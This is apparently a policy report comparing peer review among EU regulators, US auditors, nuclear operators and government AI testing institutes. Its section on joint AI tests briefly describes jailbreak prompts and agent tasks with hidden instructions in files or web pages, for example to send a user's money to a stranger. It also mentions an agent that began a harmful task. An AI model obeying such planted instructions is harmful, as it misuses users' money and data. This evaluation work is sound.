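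The two mechanisms differ in how good the authority's own solution would be. Under a shadow of hierarchy it would be a workable second best, while under a penalty default it would be a disaster for everyone. Sabel and Zeitlin treat Florence as a penalty default because competition law deals with individual cases after the event, and no court could have designed a system of grid charges that way. Eberlein prefers the term "shadow of hierarchy", but he too says that the Commission could not have taken over the forum's work. They agree on the most important practical point, that the discussions needed official power behind them but could not have been replaced by it. Rangoni (2023), in *Experimentalist governance from architectures to outcomes*, compared electricity, gas, communications, financial services and medicines and reached a similar conclusion, finding that a combination of the two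 mechanisms typically helped regulators to get past deadlock.

The distinction still affects whether anyone believes the threat. An authority with a decent solution of its own loses little by imposing it. If its solution would be a disaster, the authority would share the blame, so the parties may reasonably guess that it will back down. The EU reduced this problem in 2003 by creating a committee of member states that could impose binding rules by a qualified majority if the Florence Forum deadlocked. Sabel and Zeitlin call this a penalty default too, but it looks closer to a shadow of hierarchy, since the committee could presumably have adopted something like the proposals the forum had already discussed.

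### Reviews without a sanction

The open method of coordination was the EU's attempt to use the cycle in areas where governments would not give it the power to make law. EU leaders launched it at a summit in Lisbon in March 2000, drawing on an earlier strategy for employment, and soon extended it to poverty, pensions and other subjects. Governments agree on common objectives and, in some fields, on indicators such as employment rates by age and sex. Each then writes a national plan or report, which officials from the other countries examine in committee. The Commission and the Council of ministers can follow the review with a joint recommendation in employment policy, but not in pensions or social inclusion. In either case, a government faces no penalty beyond criticism, which it is free to ignore.

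By early 2005 there was widespread concern that member states had made little progress towards the Lisbon targets. A new Commission proposed replacing many of the reviews with one-to-one talks between itself and each government. Campaign groups objected, with support from the European Parliament and some governments, and saved the reviews of social policy. They evidently found the process useful. Employment depends on much besides peer review, so the missed targets are not strong evidence against it, but they left its supporters with few results to cite.

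Sabel and Zeitlin reply to sceptics that, as a rough rule of thumb, where one process lacks sanctions, another in the same field usually carries severe ones. The EU's guidelines on national budgets, for instance, came with limits on deficits and debt. This rule is hard to test because EU law covers so much that a determined observer could nearly always find a related provision for a government to fear.

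Health and safety at work is a closer comparison, because the EU tried both legal enforcement and cooperation between national authorities. In June 1994 only one member state had written all the relevant directives into its own law. The Commission sent governments 30 formal warnings, decided nine times to take a country to court, and won four rulings. By 1999 compliance had reached 95 per cent. The Commission could check national laws this way, but it lacked the staff to find out what happened in workplaces.

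An agency in Bilbao, founded in 1994, was supposed to help by linking the national authorities and spreading information about good practice. Sabel and Zeitlin summarise research by Smismans, who interviewed people involved in the agency's work. One told him national representatives mainly wanted its reports to state their own country's position correctly, and took hardly any interest in the other countries' reports. The agency also depended on national administrations for information about their own performance, and they were reluctant to report failures because the Commission might use the information against them in court. Smismans found no proof that the agency had improved the application of EU law.

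The agency did not systematically review each country's results, so its difficulties do not show that a proper peer review would have failed. They do show a weakness in the usual remedy of outside pressure. The prospect of a court case made governments pass the required laws, but it also gave them a reason to hide how badly the laws were working. A penalty default can avoid this if it penalizes those who withhold information and gives those who admit a failure a chance to correct it. Similarly, an AI evaluator that expects to lose its contracts for admitting a flawed test will probably not tell its peers about the flaw.

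Even where a sanction exists, its effect can be hard to judge. Under one EU procedure, a company with a medicine approved in one country could ask others to recognise the approval, and the European Medicines Agency could settle disagreements by binding arbitration. Very few cases went to arbitration. Kelemen, a political scientist, took this to mean that the threat alone had persuaded national authorities to accept one another's decisions. Feick, who also studied the agency, argued that companies often withdrew their applications when another country objected. If Feick is right, many disputes ended without the authorities agreeing.

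None of these examples clearly shows peer review succeeding without official power behind it. The comparison of auctions in Florence comes closest, but the Commission chaired it and could have used its legal powers. Peers seem able to discover a better method without much pressure, but when some of them would lose by adopting it, somebody must be able to penalize those who refuse. AI evaluators might likewise agree quite easily on a better way to run a test, but find it much harder if the new method would discredit results that one of them had already published.

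### Financial supervisors before and after the crisis

From 2001 the EU reorganised its financial regulation. Legislators were to set broad principles, and the Commission was to work out detailed rules with representatives of the member states. Committees of national supervisors, for securities, banking, and insurance and pensions, were then to make sure that countries applied the rules consistently. They issued guidelines and reviewed one another's work, but had no power to put anything into effect.

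Sabel and Zeitlin presented this in May 2007 as "prudential regulation in advance of failure", since the EU had reformed the system without waiting for a crisis. They cited an assessment that regular meetings between specialists should improve the quality of regulation. According to the same assessment, supervisors knew their countries' financial centres were competing for business. Such rivalry can make peers more willing to criticise each other, but it can also reward the supervisor who is most lenient with local banks.

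The global financial crisis began within months. According to Zeitlin and Rangoni, this crisis and the European debt crisis that followed exposed the danger of open banking markets with incompletely harmonised rules. Banks could exploit the differences between countries, and trouble spread across borders. Supervisors had weak arrangements for cooperating and for managing a crisis. The committees could criticise a lenient supervisor, but they had no authority to overrule one when a bank was in trouble.

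In 2011 the EU replaced the committees with authorities that had stronger powers. One of them, the European Banking Authority, can propose technical standards that become binding if the Commission endorses them, and the Commission must give compelling reasons if it refuses. Supervisors must also "make every effort" to follow the authority's guidelines, and peer reviews, which the reform kept, examine whether they do. National supervisors still sit on the board that runs the authority, and their decisions there carry more legal weight than the committees' decisions did.

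In 2014 the eurozone countries went further and put their largest banks under the direct supervision of the European Central Bank, which can order a bank to hold more capital. This was partly meant to break up the "cozy relationships" between banks and national supervisors, which many people blamed for lax oversight before the crisis. The earlier peer reviews were poorly placed to address this problem, because supervisors who are close to their own country's banks are unlikely to object when their peers are too.

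Peers still play a large part in the new system. Representatives of national authorities hold 21 of the 27 votes on the board that approves its major decisions. Teams of central bank and national officials supervise the large banks and compare their methods with those of other teams. The central bank can take over supervision of a smaller bank from a national authority, but Zeitlin and Rangoni found that it had never done so.

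### A tighter version of the model

Zeitlin and Rangoni examined how much of the original cycle survives in electricity and banking, where countries depend heavily on one another. They interviewed European and national officials, read official documents and reconstructed how the rules had changed. In electricity they studied access to networks, charges, regional security, market manipulation, and the codes that govern cross-border trade. Nearly all the rules applied equally to every member state. They had also become far more detailed, growing from a ten-page directive in 1996 to codes of hundreds of pages.

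Although these rules resemble ordinary central regulation, regulators, grid operators and companies had helped the Commission develop them by comparing experience in different places, and expected to revise them in the same way. The researchers found extensive use of this process in four of the five subjects and moderate use in regional security. In banking supervision, officials similarly adapted detailed common methods to individual banks and updated the methods after reviewing the results.

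In a later article, *How the European Union reconciles uniform regulation with legitimate diversity* (2026), Zeitlin and Rangoni add medicines and competition policy to the comparison. They call the result a "tighter" experimentalist architecture, in which everyone follows the same rule at any given time, but the rule can change after a review of how it has worked locally.

The tighter version removes much of the local discretion in the second step of the cycle. That is sensible where one country's experiment could cause blackouts in neighbouring countries, but it leaves the peers with less to compare. The Florence Forum could recommend auctions because some borders used them while others did not. If every border had followed one rule from the start, reviewers could have found that it worked badly, but not which alternative would work better. Uniform rules therefore need some room for trials,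 and the electricity rules did leave national regulators some discretion.

Zeitlin and Rangoni's evidence is stronger on how officials make rules than on whether they are answerable. Much of it comes from people who took part in the rulemaking, and Zeitlin helped to create the theory he is testing. He and Rangoni count acceptance by national and European officials and by stakeholders as a sign of legitimacy. Officials may well accept a rule more readily when they have helped to write it, but their acceptance is weak evidence that they are answerable to households that pay for the grid or savers whose money is in the banks.

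### What the public could see

The Commission published the minutes and papers of the Florence Forum, and consumer groups had seats there. A determined outsider could follow the debate, though few people were likely to be interested in the pricing of cross-border electricity flows. In finance, wider consultation made the system more accessible but also more complicated, and Sabel and Zeitlin saw a risk that large countries and the industry would dominate it.

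The European Medicines Agency was more open than most of its national counterparts, yet critics complained that it published only a small part of the information behind its decisions. Seven members of one of its scientific committees wrote to the European Parliament during a review of the agency in the early 2000s. They wanted the agency to publish minority opinions so that outsiders could learn when the experts had disagreed.

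## Peer review among US auditors and nuclear plant operators

Two American schemes, in which private organisations reviewed one another, are closer to the situation of AI evaluators than the European networks are. Audit firms, which check companies' accounts for investors, began theirs in 1977. Companies that run nuclear power stations created theirs after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. Congress took the most important part of the auditors' scheme away from the firms in 2002, while the nuclear scheme continues.

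### How auditors reviewed one another

Peer review helped US auditors keep government inspectors out. According to Löhlein's survey of 47 studies, *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (2016), a congressional subcommittee demanded federal inspection of audit firms in 1976, after frauds at Equity Funding and Penn Central. The profession's national body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), responded with voluntary reviews, but many firms did not take part. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, then threatened to start its own inspections. AICPA members rejected compulsory reviews in one vote but accepted them in another in January 1988.

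Each audit firm with SEC-registered clients had to undergo a peer review every three years. It could ask the AICPA to appoint a team, use an association of audit firms, or pick another firm itself. In 914 of the 1,001 reviews that Hilary and Lennox (2005) collected for *The credibility of self-regulation*, the reviewer was another audit firm. The AICPA did not allow two firms to review each other, and Hilary and Lennox found no breach of this rule.

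Reviewers examined a firm's system of quality control. They interviewed staff and read the working papers from a sample of audits, but did not repeat the audits. They then gave one of four opinions:

- **clean**, if they found no significant weakness;
- **unmodified with weaknesses**, if the weaknesses were significant but not serious;
- **modified**, if there were serious weaknesses;
- **adverse**, if the weaknesses were very serious.

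The AICPA published the opinion with the reviewer's comments and the firm's reply. An AICPA committee could ask for corrective action and have an outsider check it. Firms were rarely expelled. The Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002) describes one case, in which a firm received an adverse report and then failed to make the changes it had promised.

The Public Oversight Board was supposed to oversee the scheme for the public, but the audit firms funded the Board through their membership dues. In late 1999 the SEC asked the Board to check whether audit firms were obeying the rules on financial independence from their clients. Two weeks after the Board agreed, the SEC announced that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 violations. In May 2000 the AICPA section that ran the reviews refused to fund the Board's checks. The AICPA's review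 committee also rejected a proposal that reviewers treat the Board, rather than the firm under review, as their main client.

### Deloitte's review of Arthur Andersen

Deloitte & Touche reviewed Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest audit firms, in 1998 and again in 2001. The 1998 review reported no problems. Deloitte looked at 240 audits for the 2001 review, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review*. Less than a week before Deloitte was due to present its findings, Enron, an energy trader and one of Andersen's largest clients, announced that it would correct four years of accounts.

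Deloitte extended its review to other audits by Andersen's Houston office, which had audited Enron. It also examined Andersen's guidance on the kinds of transaction involved, such as deals with special purpose entities, the separate companies Enron used to keep debts off its books. It did not examine the Enron audits themselves, because the AICPA's standards typically excluded any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit, even though such audits most needed review.

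Deloitte criticised Andersen's record-keeping, its communication with clients' audit committees and its handling of the letters in which managers vouch for their accounts, according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002). Deloitte still gave an unmodified opinion. The Public Oversight Board's staff spent about 700 hours overseeing the review and agreed with the result. The board's chairman, Charles Bowsher, had been an Andersen partner from 1971 to 1981. Nothing suggests that this affected the staff's judgement, but it shows how few qualified people there were.

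The Public Oversight Board explained that an unmodified opinion gave no assurance about any individual audit. This described the scheme fairly, but it was little comfort to investors who had lost money because of a particular audit.

Some evidence also suggests that reviewers found faults and then played them down. CFO, a business magazine, summarised a Wall Street Journal story about a draft SEC report on the scheme. According to that story, the largest firms often found major flaws in one another's audits but gave each other high marks in public. In a 1999 review of KPMG, PricewaterhouseCoopers found many violations of auditing standards, and the SEC thought that conflicts of interest should have invalidated five of the audits. The SEC never finished the report. A spokeswoman said that it "just petered out" after Harvey Pitt, a former lawyer for all five of the largest firms, became chairman.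 CNN (2002) noted that there was no specific information that he had cancelled it. The account is second-hand, but if it is correct, the reviewers had the expertise to see the problems but no reason to publicise them.

In January 2002 Pitt announced a new regulatory structure that he had discussed with the profession but not with the Board, and the Board voted to disband. Congress went further that year with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB is formally private, but the SEC appoints its board and approves its budget and rules. It has its own inspectors and is funded by fees on public companies. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones every three years. AICPA peer review continued, but from 2004 it covered only audits of clients outside the SEC's remit.

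### What clients learned

Hilary and Lennox tested whether the old peer reviews gave clients useful information. They counted the SEC-registered clients that each firm gained and lost through dismissals in the 12 months after its peer review opinion. On average, the number of clients rose by 3.5 per cent after a clean opinion, fell by 0.3 per cent after an unmodified opinion that listed weaknesses, and fell by 6.8 per cent after a modified or adverse opinion.

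Hilary and Lennox found no significant link between the opinions and client changes in the preceding 12 months, which suggests that clients were responding to the opinions rather than to poor work they already knew about. Clients responded to weaknesses they could not have noticed themselves, such as a failure to keep a list of companies in which staff must not invest, but not to weaknesses they could have seen. The opinions also matched other evidence of quality, since firms with more weaknesses were more likely to have clients whose misleading accounts had led to SEC action.

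These results are better than the scheme's reputation suggests, but they come mostly from small firms. Half the firms had 25 or fewer staff, and half had at most one SEC-registered client. Three-quarters had no net change in clients. Only 41 received a modified or adverse opinion, and 12 of these lost more clients than they gained. Hilary and Lennox left out Andersen because its review ended as the Enron scandal was unfolding. Their study shows that peer review helped clients tell ordinary audit firms apart, but it can't show that peers would have exposed a dangerous failure at one of the largest firms.

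Hilary and Lennox found that firms received worse opinions from competitors, defined as nearby firms or, for national firms, other national firms. The 14 teams appointed by the AICPA were also harsher than average. In *Auditing the auditors*, Lennox and Pittman (2010) found that 18 of 26 firms with a modified or adverse opinion (69 per cent) had a different reviewer next time, compared with 283 of 881 other firms (32 per cent). There was only weak statistical evidence that firms got better opinions by switching, but reviewers who hoped to be hired again still had a reason to be lenient.

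Lennox and Pittman applied the same kind of test to 545 reports by the PCAOB's independent inspectors, issued between 2005 and 2007, and compared them with 1,982 peer reviews from 1997 to 2007. They found no significant link between the weaknesses in a PCAOB report and the clients a firm later gained or lost. Peer-review opinions were linked to these changes, though the link weakened after peer reviewers stopped looking at audits of public companies.

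They traced the difference to what each body published. Clients had reacted mainly to the peer reviewer's overall grade and to faults in the firm's quality control. The PCAOB gives no overall grade, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids it from publishing criticisms of quality control if the firm corrects the faults within 12 months. The public part of a report lists only the faults that inspectors found in individual audits.

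This does not mean that the inspectors did a worse job, because Lennox and Pittman measured clients' reactions, and a change in the law could improve audits without helping clients choose a firm. They cite research by Gunny and Zhang, who found lower-quality earnings figures among the clients of firms that the PCAOB had caught breaking accounting rules, but no significant link for peer reviews. A separate study examined 316 early PCAOB reports on small firms and found that 22 inspections had led a client to correct its published accounts.

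The PCAOB's inspectors also used the peer reviewers' earlier work. Of the firms they inspected in 2004 that had previously been peer reviewed, 12 per cent had received a modified or adverse opinion. The share fell to 3 per cent in 2005 and zero in the next two years, which suggests that the PCAOB inspected the worst firms first.

Löhlein describes the change as trading expertise for independence, since many people thought peers knew more and inspectors were freer to criticise. Firms with poor inspection results often disputed the inspectors' competence, though they had an obvious motive to do so. But under peer review, almost half of the reviewed firms in one survey had worked on selected files before handing them over, and a fifth could choose which audits the reviewer would see. Löhlein found that the studies as a whole linked both systems to better audits but conflicted on many points.

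### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island. US nuclear companies feared that another such accident at any plant could turn the public and politicians against all of them. Later that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sets standards for running plants and checks whether its members meet them. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared risk.

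INPO's teams visit each plant, watch people at work, and present their findings to the company's chief executive at an exit meeting. The institute also gives the plant an overall rating, which in the 1980s ran from 1, the best, to 5. The ratings are confidential, but Rees describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives how each company had scored. The people whose opinion probably mattered most to an executive could therefore see when his company had scored poorly.

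A bad INPO rating could embarrass a company and also raise its insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer took the ratings into account. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, had an inspector at every plant and could issue fines or close a reactor. Rees considered the threat of NRC action essential to INPO's influence.

### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was a test of all these pressures. INPO repeatedly warned the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the warnings in a confidential letter to a committee of the company's board. Philadelphia Electric's president, John Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

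INPO's evaluators found clear signs of decline at the plant in December 1984 and told the two top executives. They came back a year later, earlier than usual, and gave the plant the lowest rating. Management was so defensive at the exit meeting that INPO sent the chief executive a special letter. Pate also met him privately in April 1986 after operators mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. INPO raised the rating to 4 after an evaluation that October.

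The regulator, the NRC, was also worried. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 and described a "generally complacent attitude" among the operators. In November its chairman met the chief executive to express concern. Neither the peers nor the NRC had forced a lasting change by 31 March 1987, when the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on duty.

The company then asked INPO to form a five-person industry panel to advise on the plant's recovery, but did not properly consult the panel on its plan. In August, Pate warned the board committee that the company's basic approach to running its reactors had not changed. In September, executives told the NRC that the problems were mainly at the plant, not at headquarters. The NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, responded with a rebuke that his spokesman called the strongest he had ever heard from Zech, according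 to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). INPO again gave the plant its lowest rating that month. When INPO's team presented further problems in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, whether they realised the company had just reorganised.

Pate also had to argue for access to the company's investigation. Executives refused INPO's first request in December 1987 and strongly resisted a second. He insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts, and they finally let one INPO manager read the papers at headquarters. The manager found about seven inches of documents, mostly interviews, with no written analysis. Witnesses described operators playing video games, having rubber-band fights and once all being asleep in the control room.

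Pate called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", according to *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom*, a page by the local campaign group TMIA. When Austin forwarded the letter, he wrote that it raised no new substantive issues, but he accepted that management was fully responsible. By then the company had hired 29 outsiders for its nuclear division and was looking for another to lead it. Austin resigned soon afterwards, and the chief executive retired early. Zech (1988) told Congress that the company needed substantial changes at every level before the plant could restart.

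INPO had recognised the danger more than two years before the shutdown and traced it to management as well as the operators. Its warnings were far more candid than the public opinions of audit reviewers. But its warnings, low ratings and private meetings did not persuade the chief executive, who was willing to put up with them. INPO had more success once the NRC had closed the plant, because the shutdown was costing the company money and the board then had a reason to listen. The case supports Rees's view that peer pressure needed the regulator, but INPO and the NRC were both pressing the company from 1986, so it is hard to say how much either would have achieved alone.

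### Which differences matter for AI evaluators

The five questions give different answers for the three arrangements:

| Question | Audit peer review | PCAOB inspection | INPO evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may demand an explanation? | A reviewer, usually one the firm chose | Inspectors with legal authority | A team from the industry's institute |
| What do they see? | Quality controls and a sample of audits, usually none under litigation | Quality controls and a sample of audits | The plant and its staff; some records only after argument |
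| Can they press further? | Yes, but the firm can change reviewer | Yes | Yes, through repeat visits and appeals to the board |
| What follows from a bad verdict? | Corrective action, lost clients, rarely expulsion | Correction; possible enforcement | Embarrassment, higher premiums, closer attention |
| Can the public find out and act? | It can read the opinion and comments | It can read part of the report | Not from the ratings, which are confidential |

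Nuclear companies had a strong reason to care about the weakest plant, because an accident there could hurt them all. Most of them also had regional monopolies in the 1980s, so they could help one another without losing customers. Audit firms shared some risk, since the Enron scandal ended self-regulation for all of them, but they could also win a disgraced rival's clients. Private AI evaluators are more like the audit firms. A disaster involving a model that had passed an evaluator's tests might discredit the whole field, but a smaller failure could send that evaluator's clients to its competitors.

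Audit firms received harsher opinions when competitors reviewed them, which suggests that a rival may be more willing to report a fault, though it may also exaggerate one. An AI evaluator could reasonably accept a competitor as its reviewer if the evaluator had a right to reply and a third party could look at the evidence.

The audience for a verdict affects how frank it is. Confidentiality helped INPO's evaluators to be blunt and plants to admit mistakes, but people living near a failing reactor had to rely on the NRC for information. Audit reviewers published their opinions, which helped clients but gave reviewers a reason to soften their criticism. AI evaluators could give peers a full technical report and publish a summary with an overall grade. The PCAOB's experience suggests that a summary without the grade and the faults in quality control would omit much of what clients want to know.

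Both industries funded their own peer review schemes, so industry funding alone cannot explain why one was more candid. A more telling difference is that an audit firm could choose and replace its reviewer, while a nuclear company could not replace INPO with a more lenient institute. The AICPA's refusal to fund the independence checks also shows that those under scrutiny may withhold money just when the scrutiny becomes uncomfortable.

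Developers have similar power over AI evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, says that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. It calls for standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors, and for a supervisory body modelled on the PCAOB. If evaluators could choose their own peer reviewers, they could shop for lenient ones, as audit firms could. A common body that assigned reviewers and collected the reviewers' fees in advance would make this harder.

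AI evaluators are furthest from meeting the condition that a regulator be ready to step in if peer review fails. The NRC had its own inspectors and could stop a nuclear company from earning money at a plant. The SEC's threat of public inspection helped make peer review compulsory for audit firms, but it did not make reviewers candid. Private evaluators of advanced AI models generally have no comparable regulator behind them. A client could still refuse to rely on an evaluator that had failed a peer review, but the developers who commission tests may not want the strictest evaluator. Insurers might be more demanding. If they covered losses from AI systems and trusted a peer rating of evaluators, they could charge a developer more for relying on a poorly rated one.

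## The international network of government AI testing institutes

Government institutes that test AI models are natural peers. Ten of them belong to an international network, which began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. They signed a mission statement and reviewed a first joint test, according to *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024).

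In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members changed the name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement.

Members of the network seem to have very few obligations that other members could enforce. The network's published test reports and guidance do not require them to join a joint test, release results or let others inspect their methods. The US did not take part in the July 2025 joint test, but it remained a member and hosted the San Diego meeting five months later.

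Members also have national aims. The US member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST promised in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. These differing interests need not undermine joint measurements, and Grant and Keohane saw such differences as the main protection against collusion in networks of officials.

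### Testing chatbots in ten languages

The US, the UK and Singapore ran a pilot just before the San Francisco meeting. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta, on three benchmarks as a "proof-of-concept" for international testing, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The US institute tested the model in 14 languages and found that it did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. Other members gave "input", but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) points out that the pilot report does not name them.

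Singapore, Japan and the UK led a larger exercise, announced in February 2025. It had a cybersecurity part, but most of the published detail is about language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated up to 699 English prompts into nine other languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. Singapore gave the prompts to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged whether each response was safe and relevant, and people who spoke the language checked its judgments.

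Human evaluators judged an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's responses acceptable, and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results were generally a little worse in other languages than in English. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about 50 per cent of at least one model's responses to jailbreaking attempts were acceptable.

Human reviewers and the judging model disagreed on 18.9 per cent of Japanese responses and 15.0 per cent of Telugu ones. Disagreement was above 5 per cent in six of the ten languages. The disagreements most often involved responses that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one prompt, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and wanted to run a DNA test on it. The tested model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what the test would need. The judging model accepted the response because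 of the warning, but the human reviewer thought the detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

Human annotators were not entirely consistent either, and sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. The Canadian team, which assessed the Cantonese responses, found that the right answer could depend on the country. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help to infringe the copyright in a work by T.S. Eliot, but in Canada that copyright had expired in 2016. Foreign peers can catch problems like this, which a reviewer from the country where the test was written might easily miss.

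Japan and Australia also repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on slightly different computing set-ups. Repeating a test comes closer to checking a peer's work than annotation does, because the second institute has to produce the responses itself.

### Testing agents

All members except the US took part in the July 2025 exercise, which tested agents (AI systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks). The network published the results to coincide with a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) stress in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the aim was to improve testing methods, and that the models' scores mattered less.

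Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as email and file search. The tasks put the agents in three situations:

- The user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport.
- The request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger.
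- The request was innocent but vague or risky. One user asked the agent to post some tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contained a password.

The larger model passed between 33 and 57 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14 and 35 per cent. Two other models acted as judges. One disagreed with the human annotators on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent, with the highest rates mostly in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Judging an agent is harder than judging a chatbot's answer, because the judge must follow a series of actions. In one case a judging model identified that the agent had begun a harmful task but still recorded an "outright refusal".

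The annotators also disagreed on questions such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. In doubtful cases, some gave a pass or fail while others preferred to mark the task as impossible to assess, and this choice can change a score. The Canadian contributors put the larger model's pass rate in English at 57.1 per cent, and the French contributors put it at 60 per cent. Leaving out about eight unassessable tasks could produce this difference, although Seah and colleagues do not explain the gap.

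The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cybersecurity part. They used two openly available models, which the report calls E and F, and two benchmarks. In both benchmarks, an agent must find a hidden piece of text by solving a hacking puzzle. Each agent had ten attempts at each puzzle. The institutes first agreed on a common set-up, then each changed different settings to see which affected the results.

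The choice of benchmark affected the success rate far more than any setting did. With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in 67.5 per cent of attempts on InterCode, which has 79 tasks, but only 10.5 per cent on Cybench, which has 40 harder tasks. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process before it had to stop made almost no difference.

Faults in the tests also lowered some scores. The instructions for one InterCode task named a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's. A more capable agent could probably have worked around many of these faults, so they do not account for all the failures. Still, an institute that looked only at the final scores would have attributed some failures to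 weak models when faulty tests had caused them.

The report's statistical analysis shows that Model E did worse at high "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random, and that Model F was unaffected, but its list of key findings reverses the two. Contributors from nine institutes worked on the report, but working together on a document is different from refereeing it. An outside reader asked to check each conclusion against the data would probably have caught the error.

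### What the institutes learned from each other

The institutes used criticism from one exercise to improve the next. After the language tests, participants complained that annotators could see the judging model's verdict before giving their own, so Singapore separated the two judgments in the agent tests. It also used two judging models instead of one. France objected that the instructions asked these models to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew, and it wrote and tried a simpler version. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) reported a follow-up with its Korean counterpart on how agents leak data during ordinary use, a problem they had noticed in the joint tests.

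Dynamic accountability is most useful in cases like this one, which resembles the Florence Forum's comparison of electricity auctions. The participants had little to lose by adopting a better method because none of them had to withdraw an earlier finding.

Their opportunities to check each other's work were unequal, however. Adan and colleagues went through the published reports of all three exercises and recorded who had led, contributed and run the models:

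| Member | Exercises with a recorded role | Exercises led, wholly or in part | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent tests, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and set the scoring rules. Canada never ran a model either, so national wealth cannot fully explain which countries did. Adan and colleagues caution that the reports may leave out some of what participants did, and that Canada and Kenya may have chosen their roles.

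An institute that only receives another's transcripts can dispute how they were labelled, but it may be unable to tell whether the other institute set up the model badly or would have got different results on a second run. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participating institute get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the test. This would also make the institutes better reviewers, but it would cost more, and repeating work already done elsewhere may be hard to justify to a finance ministry. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after July 2025.

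### Agreed practices and disclosure

In February 2026 the members published a list of points on which they broadly agreed. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) summarised them in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Under these points, evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and check transcripts for faults. They should also report uncertainty, consider different languages and cultures, and make their main findings clear to non-specialists.

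The members did not settle whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, or how to test a complete AI system instead of the model inside it. They also left open how much to disclose, what to test first when money is short, and how flexible a standard report template should be.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. *Best Practice* advises third-party evaluators on automatically scored tests. It recommends that evaluators who adjust their prompts to get the best from a model do so on one set of questions and report the score on another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final test. It also recommends checking any model used as a judge against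 human verdicts on a sample, and keeping full logs along with the exact model version and settings.

The guidance builds on a NIST draft and recommends two testing tools, the UK institute's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. Shared tools make tests easier to repeat, but a flaw in one could cause the same mistake at every institute that uses it.

The document excludes tests of agents and safeguards, studies of whether AI helps people carry out harmful tasks, and the interpretation of results. These include some of the evaluations that governments care about most, and experts are least likely to agree on them. Members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

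Individual members have published papers on some of the open questions. France's institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited resources to start by identifying the decision a test will inform and which results would change it. They can then run a quick, cheap test to see whether a longer one is worthwhile. This is sensible, but it gives the decision-maker a good deal of influence over what gets tested.

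The Canadian institute's paper on disclosure, published by the innovation ministry, ISED, is the most relevant to accountability. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the authors argue for openness by default. At a minimum, evaluators should publish:

- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it applies to;
- the method;
- the model or system tested, with its settings;
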